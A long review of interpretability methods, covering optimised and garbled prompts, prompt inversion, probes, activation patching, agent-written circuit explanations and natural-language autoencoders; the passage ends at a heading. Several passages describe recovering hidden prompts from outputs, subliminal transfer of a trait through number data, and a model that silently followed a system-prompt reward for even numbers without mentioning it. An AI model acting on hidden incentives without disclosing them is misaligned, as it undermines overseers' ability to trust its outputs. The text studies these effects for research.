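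A punctuation mark can influence a model's output more than any word in the prompt. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) removed tokens from natural and optimised prompts for 18 small models. In both kinds of prompt, one token typically had far more influence than the rest, and it was often a punctuation mark. For example, a model trained on children's stories was given the prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Removing the full stop changed the output distribution by 14.8, while removing "Tom" changed it by 7.65 and removing "played" by 2.13. The optimised prompt meant to match it also contained "Tom" and ended with a full stop, which again had the most influence. The optimised prompts in this study matched the natural ones only roughly, with distances of up to 10, and a classifier could tell the two kinds apart by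 the model's activations.

These findings help explain the twins, but they also weaken the case for reading a prompt as an explanation. If most of a natural sentence doesn't affect what the model writes next, the sentence's full meaning can't have produced the continuation. However, the study used plain continuation of encyclopaedia text, and an instruction-following model may well depend on more of the words in an instruction.

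### Garbled text that models can still understand

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that garbled strings can carry meaning for models. Their search looks for a string from which a model can reconstruct a given sentence. With S for the sentence, it maximises

$$\sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

over strings x, where M ranges over two models and t over several requests, such as one to translate the string into natural language. The search starts from the sentence's own words in random order, with some exclamation marks added.

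Duan and colleagues then asked ordinary questions about the garbled text. One set of questions was about invented people and things, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and the other consisted of 100 easy maths problems. These are the average accuracies, in percent, of five models that had played no part in the search:

| Version of the text | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
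| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled words (start of the search) | 54 | 27 |
| Garbled string (end of the search) | 80 | 54 |

The garbled strings do much better than the shuffled words, so they must also convey something about how the words fit together. This matters especially for the maths problems. In one, a girl has seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms, and the numbers and nouns alone are not enough to work out which numbers to multiply. But the garbled strings still lose a lot, since accuracy on these problems falls from 88% to 54%.

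The strings mostly still contain the original words, and when Duan and colleagues tried to exclude those words, performance was much worse. Calling the strings a language therefore seems like an overstatement, because much of their meaning comes from English words that a patient reader could pick out.

The search also rewarded strings for preserving the sentence's meaning, and unsurprisingly they did. AutoPrompt rewards only correct labels, so its strings may not preserve any meaning. Its film-review prompt, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", has words that suit the topic but nothing about judging whether a review is positive.

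### Recovering a prompt from a model's outputs

The objection also assumes that the two prompts do the same job, but two different prompts are almost never exactly equivalent. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend an earlier proof that a language model almost always gives different inputs different activations. They show that the same holds for its output probabilities. With unlimited data sampled from a model, the prompt that produced the data would therefore fit it better than any other prompt.

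The right prompt is hard to find in practice, but some methods can recover it exactly given the model's probabilities. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, recovered natural inputs of up to 17 tokens with no false positives. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several successive generation steps. On one test, this raised the share of hidden prompts recovered word for word from 17% to 60%.

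A search for a prompt that explains a dataset is based on much less information, usually only the correct outputs. Many prompts can make those outputs probable while assigning different probabilities to other outputs. If the data came from measurements rather than a model, there is also no original prompt to recover.

Even perfect recovery identifies only the text that someone typed in. If a model adds no matter which verb the prompt uses, like model C earlier, then correctly recovering "Add the inputs" would still give a misleading explanation of why the model added.

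### Strings that match only on the tested inputs

Hu and colleagues also show how much can depend on the choice of inputs. They studied *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers. Another copy of the model, trained on these numbers, may then start to name cats as its favourite animal.

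Hu and colleagues tried to recover the instruction from the numbers. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 10,000 examples for each of four animals and ran each search five times per animal. Then they used the recovered prompts as instructions and asked the model about its favourite animal.

| Prompt | Average loss on the numbers | Model names the target animal | Prompts that mention the animal |
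|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | 98% | |
| No instruction | 0.523 | 4% | |
| GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA (another token search) | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |

GBDA's unreadable strings closed 63% of the gap in loss between no instruction and the original instruction, and the readable prompts from SALVE, Hu and colleagues' own method, closed 76%. The two might have seemed similar if tested only on number sequences. But GBDA's strings had almost no effect on the model's favourite animal, while SALVE's prompts nearly always made the model favour the right animal.

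The unreadable strings fit the numbers somewhat less well than SALVE's prompts did, and a string that fit equally well might also have conveyed the preference. Still, the result is a good reason to test prompts on inputs unlike those used in the search. It's also some evidence in favor of readable prompts, which in this case were much better at predicting what would happen on a different task.

Like Khashabi and colleagues, SALVE starts with a soft prompt, but it interprets the prompt by having the model repeat its instructions in words. It builds the answer sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best fit the data when given to the model as text. A misleading description of the soft prompt would therefore score poorly, unless it happened to work well by itself.

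SALVE was less reliable when Hu and colleagues created the preference by changing the first model's activations, so there was no original instruction to find. In roughly a third of these runs, the search's candidates included a prompt that mentioned the animal, but it was not selected. Hu and colleagues suggest that a more generic prompt sometimes fits the numbers better. If so, a search can discard a readable, informative explanation because a vaguer one has a higher likelihood.

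### A readable word with an unexpected effect

Readable prompts with unrelated meanings can also lead to the same output. In an example from Nando Tezoh and colleagues, the original question was who won a Formula 1 race in France in 2018, and the target answer was Sebastian Vettel. Their model gave the same answer to "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". More examples would rule out such alternatives, but even over many inputs, a word can have an effect that a reader would not expect from its meaning.

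Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found such a word by accident. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and tuned only its embedding, so that asking for an answer described by that word produced a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack".

Hewitt and colleagues tried "Give me a lack answer" on the unmodified model, and the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed the main ingredients and added "Repeat." They call such words *machine-only synonyms* because the words have a similar effect on models but people see no relation between them.

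Asking for a "record" answer did not shorten responses, so the odd phrasing alone does not explain the effect. Perhaps the models take "a lack answer" to mean one that lacks detail, in which case the word's ordinary meaning is relevant. But few people would predict the effect, and someone who found this prompt with a search could easily conclude that the responses were supposed to be incomplete or wrong.

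### How much of the objection remains

The evil twins show that we can't infer from a prompt's success that its meaning is the reason it works, but they don't show that the meaning is irrelevant. A model could follow "Add the inputs" as an instruction and also add when given a string that resembles a maths exercise from its training data. The two prompts would then produce the same answers for different reasons, and finding the string would not change how the model treats the sentence. Controls such as "Multiply the inputs" are still needed to test whether the meaning matters.

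The objection also applies only to claims about the model. "Add the inputs" can be true of a dataset no matter how many unreadable prompts score equally well.

The overlap between prompts may be better evidence about the model than any single prompt. If several searches on the sums returned "Add the inputs", "total of both" and a garbled string containing "plus", it would be reasonable to suspect that the idea of addition helped the model do the task. If the prompts shared only the word "numbers", the model might need only a hint about the topic. Replacing the shared words, as Rakotonirina and colleagues did, would test either idea.

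But the searches would need different starting points. Many of the twins that Melamed and colleagues found began as GPT-4's guesses, so some of the words they share with those guesses may be left over from the start of the search.

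## How do prompts compare with probes and circuit analysis as evidence about a model?

Prompt search, probes and circuit analysis give different kinds of evidence about a model. A prompt search uses only the model's outputs. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the model's internal activations. Circuit analysis changes those activations and measures what happens to the output. Prompt search began partly as an attempt to improve on probes.

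### Prompts as tests of knowledge

Shin and colleagues developed AutoPrompt to find out what a model had learned before anyone trained it for a particular task, not to explain datasets. Probes seemed unreliable for this because a probe has its own weights and might learn the task itself, whereas a prompt adds no weights. They argued that a model's score with any given prompt is a lower bound on what it "knows", since a better prompt might reveal more.

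Shin and colleagues' main test used LAMA, a collection of facts in 41 relations, such as place of birth. BERT had to fill in the blank in sentences like "Obama was born in ___". AutoPrompt searched for one prompt per relation, using up to 1,000 facts that were not in the test. BERT answered correctly 31.1% of the time with hand-written prompts, 34.1% with the best prompts from an earlier method based on text mining and paraphrasing, and 43.3% with AutoPrompt's prompts. They concluded that BERT contains more facts than previously estimated.

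On classification tasks, the results don't clearly favour prompts over probes. On film reviews, RoBERTa scored 2.6 points higher with AutoPrompt than with a linear probe, while BERT scored slightly higher with the probe. For these tasks, AutoPrompt also relied on something very like a probe, because it chose the answer words with the help of a small classifier trained on the activations.

A model's correct answer can also come from a different source than the researcher assumes. In another experiment, BERT had to extract a fact from a sentence that stated it, and with AutoPrompt's prompts it was right 90.7% of the time. Shin and colleagues then falsified the sentences, for example by changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and counted "Yorkshire" as correct. Accuracy fell to 56.4%, even though they had run the search again on falsified data, because BERT had often been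 answering from memory rather than from the sentence.

### Prompts that learn the answers

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) challenged the idea of a lower bound. (This is not the Zhong who worked on D5.) An optimised prompt has no weights, but the search chooses its tokens using training examples, so they can carry information about the answers.

In each relation, some answers are much more common than others, so a program can guess some facts from the rest. For example, 72% of the places in the "continent" relation are in Antarctica. A program that always gave the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3% on LAMA. One that also looked at the words in each name, and so could work out that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe, scored 24.6%.

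A five-token prompt drawn from BERT's vocabulary of about 29,000 tokens can carry at most 74 bits of information, which is far too little to store a thousand birthplaces but enough to indicate the most common answer. AutoPrompt's string for the position a person held was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which led BERT to answer "bishop" for every person in the test. About 27% of them had been bishops, so the prompt scored about 27%.

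Even a readable prompt can do this. With the hand-written prompt for the same relation, "has the position of", BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time. The earlier mining method had added "a" to the end, which raised this to 50.9%, although a reader wouldn't think the longer prompt contained more information about bishops.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen tested how much a prompt can learn on its own by repeating the search on a BERT with random weights, which stored no facts. They used AutoPrompt and their own method, OptiPrompt, which tunes a soft prompt. OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on the random model and 50.8% on the trained one. A typical OptiPrompt has 3,840 numbers to adjust, in five embeddings of 768 each.

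AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random model, but this doesn't show that its prompts only draw out what a trained model already knows. Prompts are hard to optimise on a random model, and when only the embeddings were random, AutoPrompt found prompts that gave some correct answers. On the trained model, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time.

The researchers therefore split the test facts in two. A fact was "easy" if at least one of three models fitted to the training facts could predict it, and "hard" otherwise. These are BERT's accuracies in percent:

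| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined or paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. Most of the apparent extra knowledge could therefore have come from the training facts. The split is imperfect, since BERT may well store some of the easy facts, and some hard facts may be predictable in ways the three models missed.

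The purpose of a dataset explanation is to learn from the examples, so "most of these people were bishops" would be a reasonable finding. But the same information would contaminate a measurement of what the model already stored.

Prompts can also understate what a model stores. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) asked about each fact in many ways and found that models hold more facts than the single best prompt reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model has *encoded* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one suitable context, such as the original text up to the missing word. It *knows* the fact only if it also answers correctly when the question is reworded or reversed. By this standard, success with one optimised prompt is at best evidence of encoding.

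### Probes and control tasks

Probes have the same problem, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) had already introduced a remedy. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the activations of the language model ELMo to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word a label at random and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do it only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

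The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real labels. But the large probe is almost as accurate on the random labels, so its success may come largely from memorising each word's usual label.

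Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a model looks most informative. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making the word easier to identify.

Researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the probe with a prompt, which scored 74.5% on a control task. By that measure, prompting was the least selective method in the study, but the study's other tests suggested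 the opposite. The researchers therefore questioned whether success on random labels always measures only what the probe has learned.

Some researchers have tried to make probes more readable by training them on the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder instead of on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification datasets. Adding the autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary ones slightly lowered average performance, and the autoencoder probes often performed worse than ordinary ones when the texts changed, for example to another language.

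Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present in a model. The model might represent whether a sentence is in the past tense but never use this to predict the next word. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change its representation and check whether the model's predictions change.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts that differ in one respect:

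1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it answers "Paris". Save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", to which it answers "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but at one layer and one token, replace the activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the outputs. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the activation carried information that was enough to change it. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

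The method can also separate different kinds of information. Suppose a model receives "Add the inputs" with "2 5" and answers 7, and receives "Multiply the inputs" with "3 6" and answers 18. A researcher copies one activation from the multiplication run into the addition run. Each possible answer would suggest something different about that activation:

| Answer after the patch | What the activation probably carried |
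|---|---|
| 7 | Nothing that changed the result |
| 10 | The operation, which the model applied to 2 and 5 |
| 9 | The numbers 3 and 6, which the model then added |
| 18 | The finished answer, or both the operation and the numbers |

The second and third runs use the same prompt and weights. The researcher changes only one activation, so any difference in the output must be an effect of that change. A probe changes nothing, so it can't show that an activation affects the output. Changing the prompt is also an experiment, and the "Multiply the inputs" control shows whether the verb affects the answer. But a new prompt alters activations throughout the model, so it doesn't show which of them affect the answer.

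Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, show that a probe can read information from an activation even when patching that activation doesn't change which task the model performs. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a simple task, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it. A probe on the activation at the last token of the examples identified which of eight tasks the model had been shown with 100% accuracy. But replacing this activation with the average from another task never made the model switch tasks, whichever of the 28 layers they chose. When they set the activation to zero in one layer, the model still answered every question correctly.

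They then replaced the activations of all the example outputs at once, in layer 8. After examples of words being repeated, the model now wrote the new word in capitals 94% of the time. Replacing a single activation had no effect, probably because the other examples carried the same information. So a patch that has no effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use this kind of information, since there may be copies elsewhere.

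The successful patch is also hard to interpret. Averaged over all 56 pairs of tasks, the model switched tasks only 16.7% of the time. It never switched between writing a word in capitals and doing the same with a full stop at the end, although the operation is identical. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the activations mainly encode the format of the output. The study was small, usually with ten test inputs per pair, but it suggests that what a patch transfers may not be the task itself.

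If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, damaging one has no effect because the other still works. Patching in the opposite direction can help reveal such hidden copies, because restoring either component in a run where both are damaged brings the answer back. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes both directions, as well as path patching, which tests the connections between components. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that the choice of measurement also has pitfalls.

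Researchers also combine patching with probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

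### Do unreadable prompts take a different route?

These methods can also test whether a readable and an unreadable prompt work in the same way, which outputs alone can't show. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared three kinds of prompt on LAMA's facts: human paraphrases, AutoPrompt's strings and soft prompts. They recorded which internal units became active in two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b.

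The overlap in active units, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. In OPT-1.3b, pairs of human prompts with more similar activations gave the same answers more often, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.13 for pairs made up of a human prompt and an AutoPrompt string. So two prompts of different kinds can give the same answers without having very similar activations.

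The researchers also looked for units typical of each kind of prompt. Those typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, and those typical of soft prompts responded to punctuation and fragments of code. The researchers suggest that only natural prompts use a "genuinely linguistic circuit". That is a strong claim to base on so few units, since only 14 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one counted as typical of human prompts. The researchers also recorded the units without patching them, so the study shows that their activity differed, but not which of them produced the answers.

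Some of the difference may have a simpler explanation. One of AutoPrompt's strings for finding a place's continent was "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which beat sensible prompts such as "belongs to the continent of". The string contains "Antarctica", the most common answer in the dataset. If it worked by making that answer more likely, it scored well by favoring a common answer rather than by helping the model find each place's continent.

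The gap between natural and unreadable prompts was also smaller in the larger model, and neither model was trained to follow instructions. Rakotonirina and colleagues, including all three researchers from the earlier study, later took the idle words in natural text as a sign that unreadable prompts exploit the way models process text in general. The evidence for separate routes is therefore strongest for a few small models and a particular set of facts.

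### Instructions and examples

A prompt search turns a list of examples into a readable instruction. If a model does the same thing internally with the examples as with the instruction, the instruction is a better candidate for explaining how the model handles the examples.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied this with *function vectors*, lists of numbers that make a model perform a task when someone adds them to its activations. They come from attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers first recorded each head's average output on prompts that made the task clear. They then ran the model on an uninformative prompt and measured how much each head could help:

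$$\text{effect}(h) = p(y \mid \tilde{s}, x, \; a_h := \bar{a}_h) - p(y \mid \tilde{s}, x)$$

Here x is the input, y is the correct output, s̃ is the uninformative prompt, and a_h := ā_h means replacing the head's output with its average over the clear prompts. If this replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" after "Egypt" from 0.05 to 0.15, the head's effect is 0.10. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects.

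One study computed one vector from examples and another from instructions, for about 50 simple tasks. A larger model wrote the instructions after seeing examples, much as in instruction induction. In the best models, adding the instruction vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on inputs given without instructions or examples, so the vector did carry information about the task. But the models mostly used different attention heads for the two kinds of prompt. Of the top 20 heads for each kind, 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

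Four shared heads is still more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples activate partly overlapping mechanisms, though they say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to have found attention heads whose outputs name the task. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it most resembles. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head's output translated to "cities" when the task was to name a country's capital, whether the prompt was an instruction or a list of examples, and to "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of such heads.

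The researchers then patched the average outputs of these heads into prompts with no instruction, such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads may also explain why wording matters so much. They were more active with prompts that led to correct answers, and increasing their activity made some failed prompts work.

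The gap between 4 out of 20 and 73% overstates how much the two studies disagree, because they selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues chose the heads with the largest effects. Yang and colleagues chose heads whose output named the task, which makes it more likely that those heads respond to the task and not to the form of the prompt. Yang and colleagues also set a generous threshold, counting a head if one of its ten closest words was on a list of task words for at least 10% of the prompts.

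This suggests a test for a prompt like "Add the inputs". Suppose the examples alone activate heads that translate to "sum", and increasing the activity of these heads makes the model give more sums. Then the instruction names something that plays a part in how the model handles the examples. It still would not describe how the model adds, because a head that signals "sum" could equally trigger a table of sums or a bag of heuristics.

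### Circuits also need descriptions

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour, and it can show the steps that "Add the inputs" leaves out. But each circuit covers only a narrow behaviour. A well-known one in GPT-2 small uses 26 attention heads only to identify which person is the indirect object in a certain kind of sentence. Someone also has to describe what the circuit's components and connections do, and that description can be plausible but wrong, just as a prompt can.

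Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language models can write these descriptions. They used 84 small transformers built from known programs, so the correct descriptions were available. One transformer takes a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its first component detects each "x", and a later one takes the average.

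The agent, called HyVE, receives the circuit and some inputs and outputs. For each component, it does the following:

1. Write and run code to observe the component's activity.
2. Propose a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. Design an intervention, such as a patch, that could prove the hypothesis wrong, and run it.
4. If the hypothesis fails, propose another, up to three in total.

At the end, it assigns each component one of five general roles and describes the whole task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at assigning roles, with 79% correct, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at describing the tasks, with 83% correct. The descriptions of individual components were worse, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1.

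The three strongest models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had difficulty testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. Other tests covered only part of the hypothesis. One model proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words, but its test could not show whether the component combined anything.

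Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the tasks correctly as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it ran an intervention in only 15 cases, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the transformer, so it was explaining a dataset. A correct description of the task therefore doesn't show that an agent has understood the circuit.

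The final test of HyVE was on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro described only one fully correctly and got seven wrong. Gemini often found that a component's activity was related to the answer and concluded that the component helped produce it. This is the same mistake as treating a successful probe as proof that the model uses the information the probe finds.

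### The three methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | How it typically misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a prompt | Examples and the model's outputs or probabilities, and for some searches its gradients | The model can give the right outputs when it receives this text | The prompt may carry answers learned from the examples, or work for reasons unrelated to its meaning. A low score may only mean that the search failed. |
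| Training a probe | Activations and labelled examples | Someone can read the property off the activations at a certain layer and token | The probe may have learned the task itself, and the model may not use the information |
| Patching and circuit analysis | The ability to change activations, and inputs that lead to different outputs | Changing an activation or component changes the output on the tested inputs | Copies of the information can hide an effect, the result may not hold for other inputs, and the description of a component may be wrong |

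## What do methods that turn a model's activations into text add?

A probe can detect only a property that researchers chose in advance, and a circuit explains little until someone describes what its components do. Several methods leave this work to a language model, which describes what another model's activations represent. Like a good prompt search, these methods produce readable English, but the text describes the model's internal state rather than a dataset.

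### Labels for neurons and features

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label single neurons in GPT-2, which are internal units that each produce one number per token. They showed GPT-4 some texts with a neuron's activity on each token and asked what made the neuron active. To score the label, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity on other texts from the label alone. A label can pass this test by naming something that tends to occur alongside the real trigger. According to Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Bills and colleagues warned that such a label could fail on different data.

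*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to anything that takes text and returns a number, such as a neuron or a model of a brain voxel. The method, SASC, finds short phrases that produce high numbers and has a language model summarise them. The language model then writes new texts that fit the summary, and the summary scores well if the new texts produce higher numbers than unrelated texts. Antonello and colleagues later used the same kind of check with people in a brain scanner.

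Neither score measures how a neuron affects the rest of the model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons. Even the most confident labels were often wrong about when the neuron was active. Intervening on the neurons also had little or no effect on how GPT-2 handled the concepts in the labels.

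A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers moved from labelling neurons to labelling the features of sparse autoencoders in much the same way. This turns an activation into a list of labels, such as "addition", "single digits" and "end of a question". But the autoencoder is trained only to rebuild the activation from a few features, so a feature may not have a simple meaning. Some concepts have no feature, and someone still has to work out what the labels mean together.

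### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Each example was a prompt with activations inserted at a few placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The questions covered the model's instructions, properties of the text, and the words just before or after the activation. The researchers tested an oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

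One problem is that a question can suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can guess "yes" without using much information from the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. The oracles also confidently invented details. The paper's main proposal, which Anthropic published in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers.

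### How a natural-language autoencoder works

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a prompt that asks for a description, with an activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* predicts the activation from these passages alone. It contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

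If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training minimises the average squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2\right]$$

To make this easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

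The FVE is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. If always returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA's FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7.

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text, cut off at random points, and described the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser then learned to produce these descriptions from the activations at the ends of the snippets, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. At this stage, the verbaliser imitates Claude's guesses about what a model would represent, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces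 unknown biases.

The main training uses no summaries. It repeats three steps:

1. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one into numbers. An explanation earns a higher reward the closer these are to the original activation.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the better explanations more likely, while ordinary training brings the reconstructor's output closer to the original activations.

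A KL-divergence penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. With this training, the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

In this invented example, the activation is (0.8, 0.6) and comes from a line of comic verse:

| Explanation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A news report | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 |
| A funny poem about a rabbit | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 |
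| A funny poem about a rabbit, by a girl in a white jacket | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.02 |

The last explanation earns the highest reward even if the text mentions no girl or jacket. The reconstructor may have learned that such details go with amateur verse, in which case the false details move its guess in the right direction.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the explanation

Earlier research had found that a smaller Claude model picks its rhyme before it starts the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same behavior in Claude Opus 4.6. They used the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's explanation contained "rabbit" many times.

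To test whether this had anything to do with the model's choice of rhyme, they edited the explanation:

1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they subtracted the original version's activation from the edited one's to get a difference, Δ.
3. They added Δ to the model's real activation at the line break and let the model continue.

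In symbols, the third step is

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where α sets the strength of the change. From a strength of 0.5 upwards, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit". It mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The procedure worked about half the time, and other attempts produced oddities such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

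Like activation patching, this changes the model's internal state and measures the effect on its output. The result is good evidence that the word "rabbit" in the explanation corresponds to something in the activation that can influence the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model planned the rhyme, because adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely even if the model had no plan.

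Another experiment partly answers this. A system prompt told Opus 4.6, in code, that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and again added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not name a particular answer. Šekrst and Geld suggest a more modest reading, that the added difference works like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the state influences the model's choice but might represent the instructions rather than a belief. The experiment is also fragile, since the original behaviour did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public API.

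### Invented details

The explanation of the carrot line included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the text. Such confabulations are common. An explanation of a passage on Korean history, for example, named a historical source that was not in the passage.

To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims that explanations made about the input text. Claims about the text's general theme were right more often than claims about names and quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and try to confirm anything important by other means.

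With more training, the FVE rose, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

These checks also cover only the claims that are easiest to verify. Anyone can read the input text to see whether it mentions a white jacket, but there is no similar record for checking a claim about what the model intends.

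### Using NLAs to audit a model

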